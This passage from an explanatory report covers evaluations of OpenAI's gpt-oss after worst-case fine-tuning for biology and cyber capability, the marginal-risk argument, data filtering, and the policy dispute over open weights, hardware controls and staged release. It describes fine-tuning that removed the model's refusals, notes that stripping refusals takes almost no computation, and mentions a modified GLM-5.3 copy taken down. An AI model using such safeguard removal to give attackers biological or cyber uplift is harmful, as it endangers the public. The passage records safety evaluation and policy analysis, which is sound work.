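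The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It still scored below OpenAI's o3 on most of the company's own tests, and about the same as o3 on tests by the nonprofit SecureBio. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached that threshold in either field.

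The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. In simulated computer networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. Most failures came from poor time management, trouble using tools and giving up on promising approaches too early, which had little to do with hacking. General progress in AI removes these weaknesses, so the cybersecurity result was bound to become outdated quickly. By 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.3 could sometimes write working attacks on known browser vulnerabilities.

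OpenAI's conclusion also depended on what people could already download. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and found that on most biology tests another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss before its extra biology training. They concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to an attacker but would not significantly advance them. The other models had not been given harmful fine-tuning, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added.

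This way of reasoning can approve a series of releases that add up to a large change. If each of ten models scores two points higher than the best open model before it, each release looks minor, but the last is twenty points above the starting point. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend judging the absolute level of risk as well. They also say they may have underestimated the model because their training data was limited, their software for running it as an agent was basic, and further pretraining on the material OpenAI had filtered out might have improved it more.

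That filtering was much milder than in Deep Ignorance. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets by about half, and gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had similar general ability but was trained without the same reduction. Halving the material apparently made little difference, which suggests that a filter has to remove nearly all of it to work.

### The dispute over restricting open weights

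Supporters of durable safeguards start from the fact that a release is permanent. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that developers publish the weights of advanced models only when they have credible evidence that they can control the risks. Under that rule, better safeguards would let developers publish more models. This matters because open weights have large benefits, which Tse and colleagues describe: outside researchers can study a model's internals, hospitals can keep patient data on their own machines, and people can adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect.

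The worst-case approach will also eventually need durable safeguards. It supports a release only while the model is not too dangerous without protection, and Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may cross the High threshold if progress continues. They call for methods that prevent users from tuning a model towards certain tasks, and for wider preparation for biological and cyber threats. Such methods are at an early stage. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved problems and describes research on safety tools for open-weight models as limited.

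Gomes thinks restricting access to weights is misdirected. Fine-tuning services expose closed models to the same problem, so a ban on publishing weights would not solve it. Rules based on training computation also miss it, because removing refusals takes almost no computation. Restrictions may also push people towards unofficial copies and foreign suppliers that nobody supervises. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres of the kind needed to run large models, and only 30 of those offer suitable chips, so much of the world relies on downloadable models for any AI it can control.

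The comparison with closed models is the weakest part of this argument, because a provider that offers fine-tuning keeps control of the altered model. The evidence that restrictions displace risk is also indirect. Gomes cites the smuggling of export-controlled chips worth at least $160 million, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their staff were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show people getting around restrictions, but they don't measure what happens when a developer keeps a model's weights private.

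Gomes would put the controls in the hardware instead. Chips could keep a verifiable record of the training they perform and limit unauthorised computation, and an international body would oversee the system. This could catch large training runs. But if removing a model's refusals takes almost no computation, a limit low enough to prevent it would also block a great deal of ordinary work. Gomes acknowledges that older chips without these features would remain in use for years, and that the controls pose a risk to civil liberties.

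Staged release is one option between open and closed models, and neither side is asking for every model to be one or the other. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI gave more people access through its servers, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders a head start and kept the decision reversible for longer. It did not make the safeguards survive modification, as shown by the altered copy that Hugging Face took down in October.
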